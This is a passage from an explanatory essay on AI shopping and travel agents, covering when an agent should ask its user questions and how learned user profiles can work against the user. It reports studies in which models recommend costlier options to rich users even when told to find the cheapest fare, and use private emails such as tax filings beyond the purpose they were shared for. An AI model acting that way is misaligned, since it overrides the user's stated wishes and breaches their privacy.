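The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark in which agents help simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. Each shopper has a hidden target, which is an item that a real person bought or rated highly. The shopper starts out aware of only a few preferences, and becomes aware of another only if the agent asks, shows an example or explains, whichever the feature requires. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent recommends five items and the shopper picks one. The agent succeeds only if the shopper picks the target:

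| Model | Fashion | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Most of the models could search well enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94% when it had all the shopper's preferences from the start, but 28% in the full test. GPT-5.2 averaged 57% when it could uncover every preference just by asking questions, and also 28% in the full test. No model volunteered explanations of technical features, although the prompt included a summary of the theory. One in five of GPT-5.2's questions asked the shopper to confirm something they had already said.

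GPT-4.1 mini's average rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced its descriptions of example items with complete ones. Both models that received purchase histories scored lower in all three categories.

CoShop probably understates how much questions help. It uses statistics about past purchases to sort features for each simulated shopper, so every fashion shopper needs examples before deciding whether a garment should be waterproof. Most real shoppers could answer that question without examples. The simulated shoppers also never change their minds. Because only one item counts as correct, the test can't show whether an agent has learned which trade-offs a shopper would accept.

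The sweater study still suggests a better way to ask Ana about her time. The agent can show her two real flights, with their prices and durations, and ask which she would choose, rather than ask what an hour is worth to her, which she may never have considered.

### When a question pays

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Suppose Ana's next ordinary trip offers flight C, which costs $200 and takes 5 hours, or flight D, which costs $320 and takes 2 hours. D costs $120 more and saves three hours, so it is better for her if an hour is worth more than $40. The agent has seen her buy flight B once, which left it with these beliefs:

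| Value of an hour | Probability | D's advantage over C | Better flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 0.084 | −$75 | C |
| $30 | 0.353 | −$30 | C |
| $60 | 0.563 | $60 | D |

If the agent has to choose now, it can only go by the average over these beliefs, calculated here from unrounded probabilities:

expected advantage of D = 0.084 × (−75) + 0.353 × (−30) + 0.563 × 60 = $16.91

It should therefore buy D. If it could first learn Ana's true value, it would buy D only at $60 an hour and C otherwise. Compared with always buying C, its expected gain would be:

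expected gain with a perfect answer = 0.084 × 0 + 0.353 × 0 + 0.563 × 60 = $33.79

The answer is worth the difference, $16.88. This is also the expected loss it prevents, because without it the agent would buy D, which is the wrong choice if Ana values an hour at $15 or $30. She actually values an hour at $30 on ordinary trips, so asking would save her $30 this time.

Now suppose the agent has the same beliefs and is booking a ride, where paying $3 more saves 6 minutes. The faster ride is worse for her by $1.50 if she values her time at $15 an hour, makes no difference at $30, and is better by $3 at $60. Its expected advantage is $1.56, so the agent should book it. If the agent could ask her and learn exactly how she values her time, the expected gain would be $1.69, so the answer is worth only 13 cents.

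If Ana needs 15 seconds to read the question and reply, that time costs her about 19 cents at the agent's average estimate of $46 an hour. The agent should ask about the flights and book the ride without asking. It is equally uncertain about her value of time in both cases, so a rule like "ask when less than 80% sure" would make it ask about both. If flight D cost $220, it would be the better flight at all three values of her time, so asking would have no value.

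The agent can get the full $16.88 without knowing exactly what her time is worth. It only needs to know whether she values an hour at more than $40, so it can show her both flights and ask whether she would pay $120 more to arrive three hours sooner. But people sometimes give answers that don't match their preferences. If her answers were as inconsistent as the logit model assumes her purchases are, the question would be worth $13.20. If she gave the wrong answer a third of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the agent would do at least as well by ignoring her answer and buying D.

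An answer can also improve later decisions. If Ana's answer about the ride applied to fifty similar rides, it would be worth about $6.30 in total, easily enough to justify asking once. But the agent shouldn't assume that the answer applies to rides before client meetings. The calculation covers only questions that the agent is free to skip, since some purchases should require Ana's approval regardless of the result.

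### Early methods for choosing questions

Researchers applied this calculation to individual preferences long before language models. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used it to advise pregnant women on prenatal testing. The tests can detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but slightly raise the risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depends on how a woman feels about each outcome. At the time, the usual advice was to test all women over 35, regardless of their preferences.

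The method starts with a prior based on other women's preferences. It then repeatedly selects the question with the highest value of information and uses the answer to update its estimate of the woman's preferences. It stops when the expected loss from acting on the current estimate falls below a chosen limit. In a typical question, the woman chooses between a given outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes.

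Chajewska and colleagues tested this on the recorded preferences of 51 women. The model included 108 possible outcomes but needed only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. A stricter limit raised the average to between 5.9 and 9.0 questions and cut the loss to 0.015 or less. Some interviews were much longer than average, and the longest took 16 questions.

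The method looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop too early. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a ring. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, worth about 0.05 each. The agent doesn't know which pair it is. It can choose a gamble that gives either of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, or a safe option worth about 0.75.

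Suppose the agent asks about one outcome and learns that the user loves it. The other favourite could be on either side. If the agent gambles on one side, it gets 0.95 if it guesses correctly and an average of 0.5 if it doesn't, so the gamble is worth 0.725. The safe option is still better, so the answer hasn't changed the decision. Each question on its own therefore has a value of zero, and a method that looks only one question ahead asks nothing. A second question could identify the pair and raise the result to 0.95.

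Boutilier solves this by planning whole sequences of questions with a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of decisions when something important is hidden. The model includes a penalty for each question and allows for wrong answers. The calculation is hard, so his program had to approximate it, and it sometimes got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

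### Why an uncertain agent should consult

Assistance games give an AI system a more general reason to consult people. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. Only the human knows which reward function applies, but both know how likely each possibility was at the start. In Ana's case, the unknown is what an hour is worth to her, and the shared reward is how good the trip is for her, minus the burden of any questions. Because they share this reward, the agent has a reason to ask and Ana has a reason to answer helpfully.

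That reason to ask weakens as the agent becomes more certain, even if the agent is wrong, so the agents that most need to ask may see little reason to. If Ana's air miles misled an agent into being 91% sure that she values an hour at $60, it would value her answer about C and D at $2.65 instead of $16.88. An overconfident prior from a language model would cause the same problem.

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. Earlier studies typically had about ten or fewer possible reward settings, according to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which has about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends the theory to repeated interactions, with efficient algorithms that help both players learn to act together almost as well as possible. But those algorithms also prescribe how the human should behave, and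 a user like Ana is unlikely to follow such instructions.

### Language models that calculate the value of asking

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the calculation to language models. The model first assigns probabilities to the things the user might want. For each question it could ask, it lists the possible answers and estimates how each would change those probabilities and its final choice. It subtracts a fixed penalty for asking from each question's value, asks the question with the highest result, and acts once no result is above zero.

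They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, shopping online and choosing flights. The flight task resembles the one Tsvilodub and colleagues used, but the agent can also ask about the user's preferences before it predicts the next choice. They compared the method with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when to ask, or asked until they were confident enough.

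The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This is impressive because the researchers had tuned some of the alternatives to each task and cost. The results below are for Gemini on the combined animal and medical tasks, where a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10. The scores subtract the cost of the questions:

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value-of-information score |
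|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

When each question carried a penalty of 0.20, the agent would have done better by never asking. With accurate estimates it would have stopped, so it probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Inaccurate probabilities are a likely cause, since Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence matched their accuracy less well on medical diagnosis than on guessing animals. They call the method parameter-free because it has no confidence threshold to tune, but somebody still has to set the penalty for each question, which also affects how often the agent asks.

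An agent may also be able to act first and let the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in a method called REVOIR, which treats clarification as an assistance game. A language model writes several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and, where corrections are possible, the user's corrections to possible actions. The agent asks only if it expects asking, after costs, to turn out better than acting.

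For Ana, this depends on the ticket's terms and on whether she would notice a mistake. Suppose she can cancel D free of charge for a day, C will still be available at the same price, and the confirmation shows both flights. If she always corrected a wrong purchase, buying D immediately would be worth $33.79 before counting her effort, the same as asking first. If she corrected only half of such mistakes, buying immediately would be worth $25.35, or $8.44 less than asking first. If the ticket were non-refundable, the advantage of asking first would be the full $16.88.

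Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on household tasks in which a simulated user has hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked, which suggests that using answers well matters as much as getting them.

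A separate test used ambiguous factual questions and let the user correct the agent's answer. With a small Llama model, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method. More reasoning didn't make ordinary agents consult the user more. When GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort was above "low", it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to consider whether to ask. REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it could miss a two-question sequence like the one in Boutilier's example. It was also tested only with simulated users.

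### Choosing a question the user can answer

The agent also has to consider how hard a question is to answer. If two flights are almost equally good for Ana, the agent can't predict which she will choose, but she may not know either, and her answer will be close to random. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), a study of robots that learn what their users want, accounts for the person's uncertainty as well as the robot's. In simulations, its method asked easier questions than a popular earlier one, and the robot learned faster.

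Methods that consider the decision itself often produce easy questions. Chajewska and colleagues found that their method's questions were usually about points far from where a woman would be indifferent. Similarly, the question about C and D tests whether Ana values an hour at more than $40, which is easy to answer for someone who values it at $15.

Explaining what a question is for can help too. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot ask for comparisons that targeted features the person's earlier input had left unclear, and explain which features to focus on. In simulations, the targeting improved on a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, targeting and explanations each helped, and the two together helped more. To learn how much Ana minds layovers, her agent could offer two flights that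 differ mainly in their layovers and tell her that the question is about layovers.

### Limited attention and good timing

Before interrupting Ana, the agent can look for the answer itself. It may find in her calendar or email that a trip is for a client meeting, for example. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model how long it should keep looking. If p is the probability that the records contain the answer, and α is the probability that one search finds an answer that is there, then after k failed searches:

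chance that the next search succeeds = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. At some point, another search is no longer worthwhile and the agent should ask the user.

An agent with other work to do may be better off asking earlier, because the user can answer while the agent works. Ana's agent could ask about the flight, then compare airport transfers while it waits. If it finds the answer first, it can withdraw the question. The decision gets harder when several agents share one person's attention, since answering one question delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that ranking the questions by looking at each agent's task separately can't always give the best order.

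Their own method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for deciding when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a case study with language-model agents that made purchases for a company. The model assumes that answers are always correct and that the agents know every cost and probability. Ana's agent would have to estimate those costs and probabilities.

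An answer that reaches an agent late in a task can be almost useless. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed essential information from tasks and gave it back to the agents at set points during the work. The figures below, from a benchmark of tasks that require various software tools, show the probability of at least one success in three attempts. "Goal" means the task didn't specify exactly what to produce, and "input" means it didn't specify which data to use.

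| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through a task. But most of the gain had gone by 30%, when success was only 0.03 above the level without the information. The exact figures are uncertain because the samples were small. The result for goals is much clearer, and it makes sense for travel. Ana's agent should ask about the purpose of a trip before it chooses anything, because the flight, hotel and transfers may all depend on it. The agent can wait until much later to ask which seat she wants.

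The models the researchers tested didn't time their questions well on their own. Each model ran 100 sessions on a set of office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may ask sooner.

### Where the benefits and costs come from

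All these methods depend on estimates of how much an answer would help and how much the interruption would cost:

| Method | Where the benefit comes from | Where the cost comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chajewska and colleagues | Other women's recorded preferences and a medical model | No cost per question, only a limit on expected loss |
| Boutilier | Invented priors and decisions | A fixed number for each question, from 0.01 to 0.08 |
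| Dong and colleagues | A language model's probabilities and the task's scoring | A fixed number for each question, set by the experimenters |
| REVOIR | A language model's guesses, simulated answers and scores | Word limits that the user can adjust, or a fixed number |
| Wang and colleagues | Known probabilities and costs of delay | Separate amounts for notifying the person and for their time answering |

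None of them measured how much an interruption burdens a real user. REVOIR's word limits show how arbitrary the penalty for a message can be. In the test with ambiguous questions, a message carried no penalty until it reached its limit, 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user in the main comparison. The penalty then rose steadily to 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the limit. Under that rule, a 20-word question carries no penalty even if it reaches Ana in the middle of a client meeting.

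An agent that books travel can start with a better estimate of what a question costs the user, because it can time her replies. A reply that takes fifteen seconds costs her between 6 and 25 cents if her time is worth $15 to $60 an hour. That leaves out the cost of interrupting her train of thought, which could be much higher. The agent might learn about that cost from when she replies promptly and when she ignores its questions.

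For C and D, a rough estimate of the cost of asking is good enough, since a question worth $13 is worth asking whether it costs Ana 20 cents or $5. For the ride, a few cents could change the decision, but a mistake would also cost only a few cents. The cost is hardest to judge when a trip raises many small questions. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same cost, but a tenth question in a row probably annoys people more than the first. Chajewska and colleagues point out that a follow-up on the same subject can be easier to answer than a question on something new. An agent that counted every question as 19 cents could justify asking Ana twenty of them before a single flight, which would leave her doing most of the planning.

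## Keeping the learned profile from working against the user

The agent's profile of Ana is everything it has stored or inferred about her. A good profile spares her most of those questions, but it can also cost her money. The agent may spend more because she seems rich, and sellers may use the way it shops to work out how much she would pay. Booking sites can also steer the agent towards a worse purchase, even when its profile of her is accurate.

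### More expensive options for richer users

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran about 325,000 experiments to see whether agents treat rich and poor users differently when both make the same request. They gave 13 language models a list of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, costing between $91 and $883. Other experiments used 200 health insurance plans or 200 doctoral programmes in computer science.

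The 32 invented users, all called Alex, covered every combination of two possible values each for finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each request included one of four goals and a reason that revealed nothing about wealth, such as "I need to make a decision soon". For flights, the goals were any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable, or one under $200. The model searched the list and could look up facts about the user, then recommended five options. The researchers averaged the prices of those five and compared the averages for the 16 rich users with those for the 16 poor ones.

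Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to rich users in every category with usable results. These are the gaps for five of the 13 models when they could look up all five facts, averaged over the four goals:

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | Not usable |
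| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

More capable models weren't reliably better, so there is little reason to expect newer ones to avoid the problem. But reading about a user's finances doesn't always cause it. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% of trials and barely changed its flights, while Qwen3.5-9B looked them up in 95% and had a gap of $138.

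Knowing the user's profile raised the cost of the models' recommendations for rich users more than it lowered it for poor users. Flights recommended to rich users cost $85 more on average than those recommended to a user the models knew nothing about, while flights recommended to poor users cost $51 less. For insurance, the differences were $172 more and $14 less a month. This may be partly because the models already favoured fairly cheap options when they had no profile, which left less room to go lower.

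When users asked for the cheapest flight, the gap between the average fares recommended to rich and poor users was $21 for GPT-5, $20 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $208 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's recommendations averaged $336 for rich users and $128 for poor ones, although one passage in the paper describes the $208 difference as the amount above the cheapest fare.

Because these are averages of five recommendations, they don't show which flight an agent would have bought. A model that listed the cheapest flight first for everyone, then added nicer ones for rich users, would also produce a gap. In a worse case that Priyanshu and colleagues describe, a user asked for the most affordable fare and the agent recommended a $601 business-class ticket when a $91 ticket was available. They also found that models rarely mentioned weighing price against anything else.

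### What hiding personal data did

The researchers then hid one fact at a time, or replaced the facts with an inbox of ten emails. The table shows the flight gap between rich and poor users for three of the models:

| What the model could see | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five facts | $107 | $198 | $177 |
| All except finances | −$11 | $4 | $17 |
| All except job | $117 | $224 | $197 |
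| All except health | $92 | $176 | $155 |
| All except life events | $113 | $214 | $178 |
| All except neighbourhood | $119 | $214 | $178 |
| All ten emails | $23 | $59 | $91 |
| Two emails of its choice | $68 | $248 | $175 |
| Email subject lines only | $1 | −$2 | −$1 |

The study's design almost guaranteed that hiding finances would seem to solve the problem. The researchers assigned the five facts independently, so rich users were no more likely than poor ones to have a senior job or live in an expensive area. With finances hidden, nothing shown to the model differed systematically between the two groups. In real life, wealth tends to go with jobs and addresses, so even if Ana's bank balance were hidden, her job and address would still give her agent plenty of clues about her wealth.

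Hiding other facts often widened the gap, perhaps because the model gave more weight to finances. Hiding the user's job raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month.

The emails had the same subject lines for rich and poor users, so the model had to open them to tell the users apart. Under "Your Annual Tax Filing", for example, a rich user's email mentioned capital gains of $847,000 and a poor user's mentioned an income of $31,400. Claude and Gemini showed larger gaps between rich and poor users when limited to two emails than when allowed to read all ten. Gemini opened both of the emails about money first in 97% of trials, so it had little other information to use. Limiting how much an agent may read is therefore a poor safeguard if the agent chooses what to read.

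### Personalisation or overriding the user

If Ana just asks for a flight to Chicago, the agent could be right to spend more because she is rich. A dollar usually matters less to a rich person, so an hour tends to be worth more dollars to them. The rich users in the study also got something for the money, such as direct flights, better cabins or insurance with lower deductibles. An agent that ignored finances would recommend slower flights to people who would pay for speed, and overly expensive flights to people short of money.

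But income is weak evidence of how much any one person values their time. Ana may have money because she is careful with it. If the agent sees a large bonus in her email and assumes her time is worth $60 an hour, it will pay $150 extra to save three hours on an ordinary trip. Her time is worth only $30 an hour on such trips, so she ends up $60 worse off and may never notice, since she can afford it.

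Ana could also object even if the guess is right. She gave the agent access to her inbox so that it could find her bookings, and it used her tax return to decide how much of her money to spend. Priyanshu and colleagues call this a breach of contextual integrity, the principle that people should be able to expect others to use information in ways that fit the setting in which they shared it.

The study can't settle which view is right for requests that leave the price open, because it didn't measure the satisfaction of real users. Its users were invented, and the researchers recorded only the models' recommendations and their prices. They acknowledge that rich users might prefer the more expensive options. Their name for the behaviour, "adversarial delegation", therefore seems too strong for these requests.

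A reasonable compromise is to let income influence the agent's starting estimate and then rely mostly on Ana's own choices. In the earlier example, four of her choices lowered the estimate from a starting average of $40 an hour to $32. If her income raised the starting average to $60, the result would rise only to $36. An agent that looks up her finances again for every booking can easily give them much more weight.

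A request for the cheapest flight is different, because the user has stated how to make the trade-off. People don't always mean "cheapest" literally, and most wouldn't want to spend a night in an airport to save $5. But this applies to poor users too, so it doesn't justify giving people who used the same words such different prices. If Ana asks for the cheapest flight before a client meeting, the agent should buy A, even if it expects this to leave her $100 worse off than B. She may have a reason that isn't in the profile, such as a client who has complained about expenses. The agent can mention B before buying and let her change her mind.

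### What sellers can learn from the way an agent shops

An agent that acts only in Ana's interest can still reveal how much she would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), one AI agent shopped for wireless headphones and another played the seller, with five products priced from about $50 to $400. A third agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

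In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer agent had a description of a consumer with no dollar amounts, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a consultant who flies often. The researchers had assigned each description a willingness to pay. In the other half, the agent had only a maximum budget and an instruction to keep it secret. The average estimates were:

| Assigned willingness to pay | Estimate when the agent had a description | Estimate when it had a secret budget |
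|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

Each extra dollar of willingness to pay raised the estimate by about a dollar with a description, but by only 21 cents with a secret budget.

The information came mainly from how the agent shopped. The student's agent questioned whether a $40 upgrade was worthwhile, while the audiophile's asked technical questions and didn't object to the most expensive model. When the researchers removed every mention of the buyer's job, lifestyle, possessions and finances from the finished conversations, each extra dollar still raised the estimate by 93 cents. When they instead rewrote the original descriptions without any financial words, the figure was 85 cents. Telling the agent to keep Ana's finances private would therefore not be enough, because an agent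 that knows she is in a hurry will ask the questions a person in a hurry would ask.

Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role in this experiment, so the agent making the estimates may have shared the buyer's stereotypes of how students and audiophiles shop. The descriptions also matched their assigned amounts only loosely. Three meant to suggest $300 produced average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. No seller used an estimate to raise a price, so the experiment shows that information leaks but doesn't measure how much more a buyer would pay as a result.

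An airline that knew Ana's time was worth $60 an hour before a client meeting could charge her $360 for flight B instead of $260. She would then be no better off than with flight A, because the airline would have taken the whole $100 she stood to gain by choosing B. In the Prague simulation, too, the passengers who cared least about price and waiting lost the most to personalised fares.

The best protection is probably to keep the part of the agent that deals with sellers from knowing much about Ana. That part can request every flight on a given date, with prices and durations, and pass the list to another part that holds her profile and does the calculation. Alavi and Nozari propose a similar intermediary that turns a personal description into a generic query. They also suggest presenting a different persona in each session, or pooling many buyers' requests so that a seller can't link a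 request to a person. They tested none of these ideas. Separating the two parts also can't hide what Ana buys, and an airline that sees her pay $80 extra for speed on every trip will still learn from it.

### How a shop can steer the agent

A shop can also influence an agent without knowing anything about the user. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces, including shops, food delivery and holiday lodging. Each task had requirements and preferences, such as a laptop under $1,000 that is as light as possible. Exactly one product met all the requirements and was best on every preference, so the agent had no trade-offs to make, unlike Ana's agent when it chooses between A and B.

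The researchers ran each task in two versions of the marketplace. One presented the products neutrally, and the other used eight common sales techniques to promote a random set of products that excluded the best one. The techniques included sponsored listings, biased rankings, countdowns, preselected extras and fees that appeared only late in the purchase. They changed the order, prominence and timing of information but not the facts, all of which the agent could find before it paid.

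Across 52 tasks and five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% with the sales techniques. The strongest of the five, GPT-5.6-Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. On the 20 general-store tasks, the same model bought the best product 100% of the time in the neutral version. Sponsored listings alone reduced that to 63.3%, biased rankings alone to 75.0% and late fees alone to 83.3%.

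Fees revealed only at checkout affect how an agent trades money for time. Suppose a site lists a fast flight at $240 and adds $50 at checkout for a bag Ana needs, while the $180 fare for flight A includes one. The fast flight saves three hours, worth $90 to Ana on an ordinary trip, and at first appears to cost only $60 more. With the bag, it costs $110 more, so it leaves her $20 worse off than flight A.

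Agents often stopped searching too soon. When the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot, the number of agents that looked at it rose from 45 to all 60, and the number that bought it rose from 0 to 48. More reasoning helped in the general store, where GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort bought the best product 90% of the time despite the sales techniques. But in a store with 2,112 products on 88 pages, it bought the best product 90% of the time in the neutral version and never in 50 attempts with the sales techniques. It stopped on the first page in all 50.

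Agents also acted on priorities the user hadn't stated. In the same large store, the researchers asked for a product with two qualities, such as a laptop with low weight and long battery life, and varied which one they mentioned first. In 86 of 100 attempts, the agent bought the product that was best on the first-mentioned quality among those it had looked at. If Ana asks for a flight that is "cheap and fast", an agent like this could assume from the word order that she cares more about saving money than time.

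To counter these problems, Li and colleagues had the agent list the user's requirements, preferences and stated priorities before it started browsing, and keep the list unchanged. They also gave it a tool to check, before buying, whether it had searched enough and whether any missing fact could change its choice. In the large store, the list and tool together raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate from zero to 80%, while similar advice in the prompt raised it to only 13.3%. Most of the gain came from checking, since the tool alone reached 66.7% and the list alone 6.7%. In the general store, using both raised the smaller GPT-5.6-Terra's success rate from 11.7% to 66.7%, but took 2.6 times as long.

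These figures come from a stress test that combined all eight techniques, so they don't show how often agents go wrong on real sites. Any purchase except the single best product counted as a failure, even if it was nearly as good. On the other hand, the simulated shops promoted products at random. A real shop could promote whatever earned it the most, and if it had also worked out what the user would pay, it could use that to choose its promotions.

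### What people accept an agent inferring

How much of a profile an agent should keep also depends on what its user is comfortable with. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them from their past conversations. Most participants were more curious than upset. Their comfort averaged about 4 out of 5 across the 215 inferences they rated, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

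Participants rated 166 of the inferences as accurate, but thought 23 of those weren't useful for the system to know. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both surprising and intrusive, giving them an average comfort rating of 1.74. Some inaccurate inferences came from treating a single request as a habit.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for ChatGPT using it to improve later conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act for the user. The last figure is discouraging for booking agents, but some participants found such tools hard to picture. The researchers also didn't ask about a platform that shops for its own users, which ChatGPT can now do.

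Participants in one study wanted to correct false inferences, restrict who could use true ones and let temporary ones expire. Some wanted to approve each action an outside tool took. The group was small and unusually familiar with AI, and the study didn't test whether these controls would lead to better decisions.

### Price limits

Of the safeguards against wealth-based steering, a price limit has the most direct evidence behind it. When users in Priyanshu and colleagues' study asked for a flight under $200, the price gap between rich and poor users nearly disappeared in most of the capable models. The limit made part of this unavoidable, because the cheapest flight cost $91 and a model that obeyed the limit couldn't have a gap of more than $109. But the remaining gaps were close to zero, so the limit seems to have done more than remove the most expensive flights.

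Gemini 2.5 Flash was again the exception, so a limit in the prompt failed with the model that had also responded least to the word "cheapest". It is safer for the payment system to enforce the limit, because a purchase over the limit then fails whatever the model does. Visa's system for AI agents lets users preset dollar limits and types of merchant, or require approval as purchases happen, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. Walmart announced in October that customers could set a spending limit for an outside agent or approve every purchase, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) gives $50 and $100 as example limits. Walmart also keeps the agent's orders separate from the customer's own, which would help an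 agent avoid learning from its own purchases.

A limit on the total price doesn't help Ana much with the choice between A and B. A $200 limit rules out B even when she has a client meeting, and a $300 limit allows B even on holiday. A limit on how much the agent may pay above the cheapest suitable fare would work better. If she set it at $180, the most she would ever pay to save three hours, it would still work in a week when every fare rose by $100. It would prevent very large errors but wouldn't correct small ones.

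None of these payment systems appears to offer such a limit. A card network would find it hard to enforce one because it sees the price of the ticket the agent bought but not the prices of the other tickets. Similarly, PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that banks may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The agent's own software would have to check the limit before sending the payment.

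### Approvals and refunds

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November for Pro subscribers in the United States, requires the user to approve every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and confirms with a security check such as a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, within set spending limits, categories or periods.

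In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues that approving every purchase makes an agent little more than "a faster checkout button". Monteiro and colleagues similarly warn that constant requests for permission could become a burden. Requiring approval only above a set amount would mean fewer requests, but it protects Ana's money better than her time. With a $200 threshold, the agent would have to ask before buying B for $260 but could buy A for $180 without asking, even before a client meeting, when choosing A would leave her $100 worse off.

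A better rule would require approval whenever another suitable flight differed from the agent's choice by more than, say, $75 or two hours. The agent would then ask about A and B regardless of which it preferred. The rule should apply even when an overconfident agent estimates that asking has little value. The request also has to show both flights, because seeing only the chosen one would give Ana no more reason to object than a receipt would. None of these sources tested whether approvals lead to better purchases, with or without the alternatives shown.

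Refundable bookings let Ana undo a mistake. Wagman gives "nothing nonrefundable without asking me" as an example of a condition users should be able to set, but cites no test of it. A refundable fare protects Ana only if she notices the mistake, so that protection is often worth less than it seems. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong flight, and Ana would notice half of such mistakes. For a holiday, where the mistake costs her $35, the right to a refund is worth only $3.50 (0.2 × 0.5 × $35). Before a client meeting, it is worth $10. She may value it more for other reasons, such as a meeting that might move, but the agent shouldn't pay $40 for a refundable fare just to insure against its own errors.

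### A profile and a receipt that Ana can check

Ana can correct a wrong estimate only if she can find it. The entries in her profile might look like this:

| Entry | Evidence | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| An hour is worth about $29 | You paid $80 to save three hours, then refused to pay $120 | Ordinary trips you pay for |
| Speed matters more than price | One message on the way to your sister's wedding | That trip only |
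| High income | An email about your tax return | Nowhere, unless you allow it |

The evidence column matters because Ana may not know whether $29 is right, but she will remember if she refused to pay the $120 only because the flight left at 6 a.m. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study used the source messages this way, to work out where an inference had come from and whether to correct or restrict it. No one has yet tested whether a readable profile improves an agent's purchases. Such a profile also puts everything a seller would like to know in one place, so the part of the agent that deals with sellers shouldn't have access to it.

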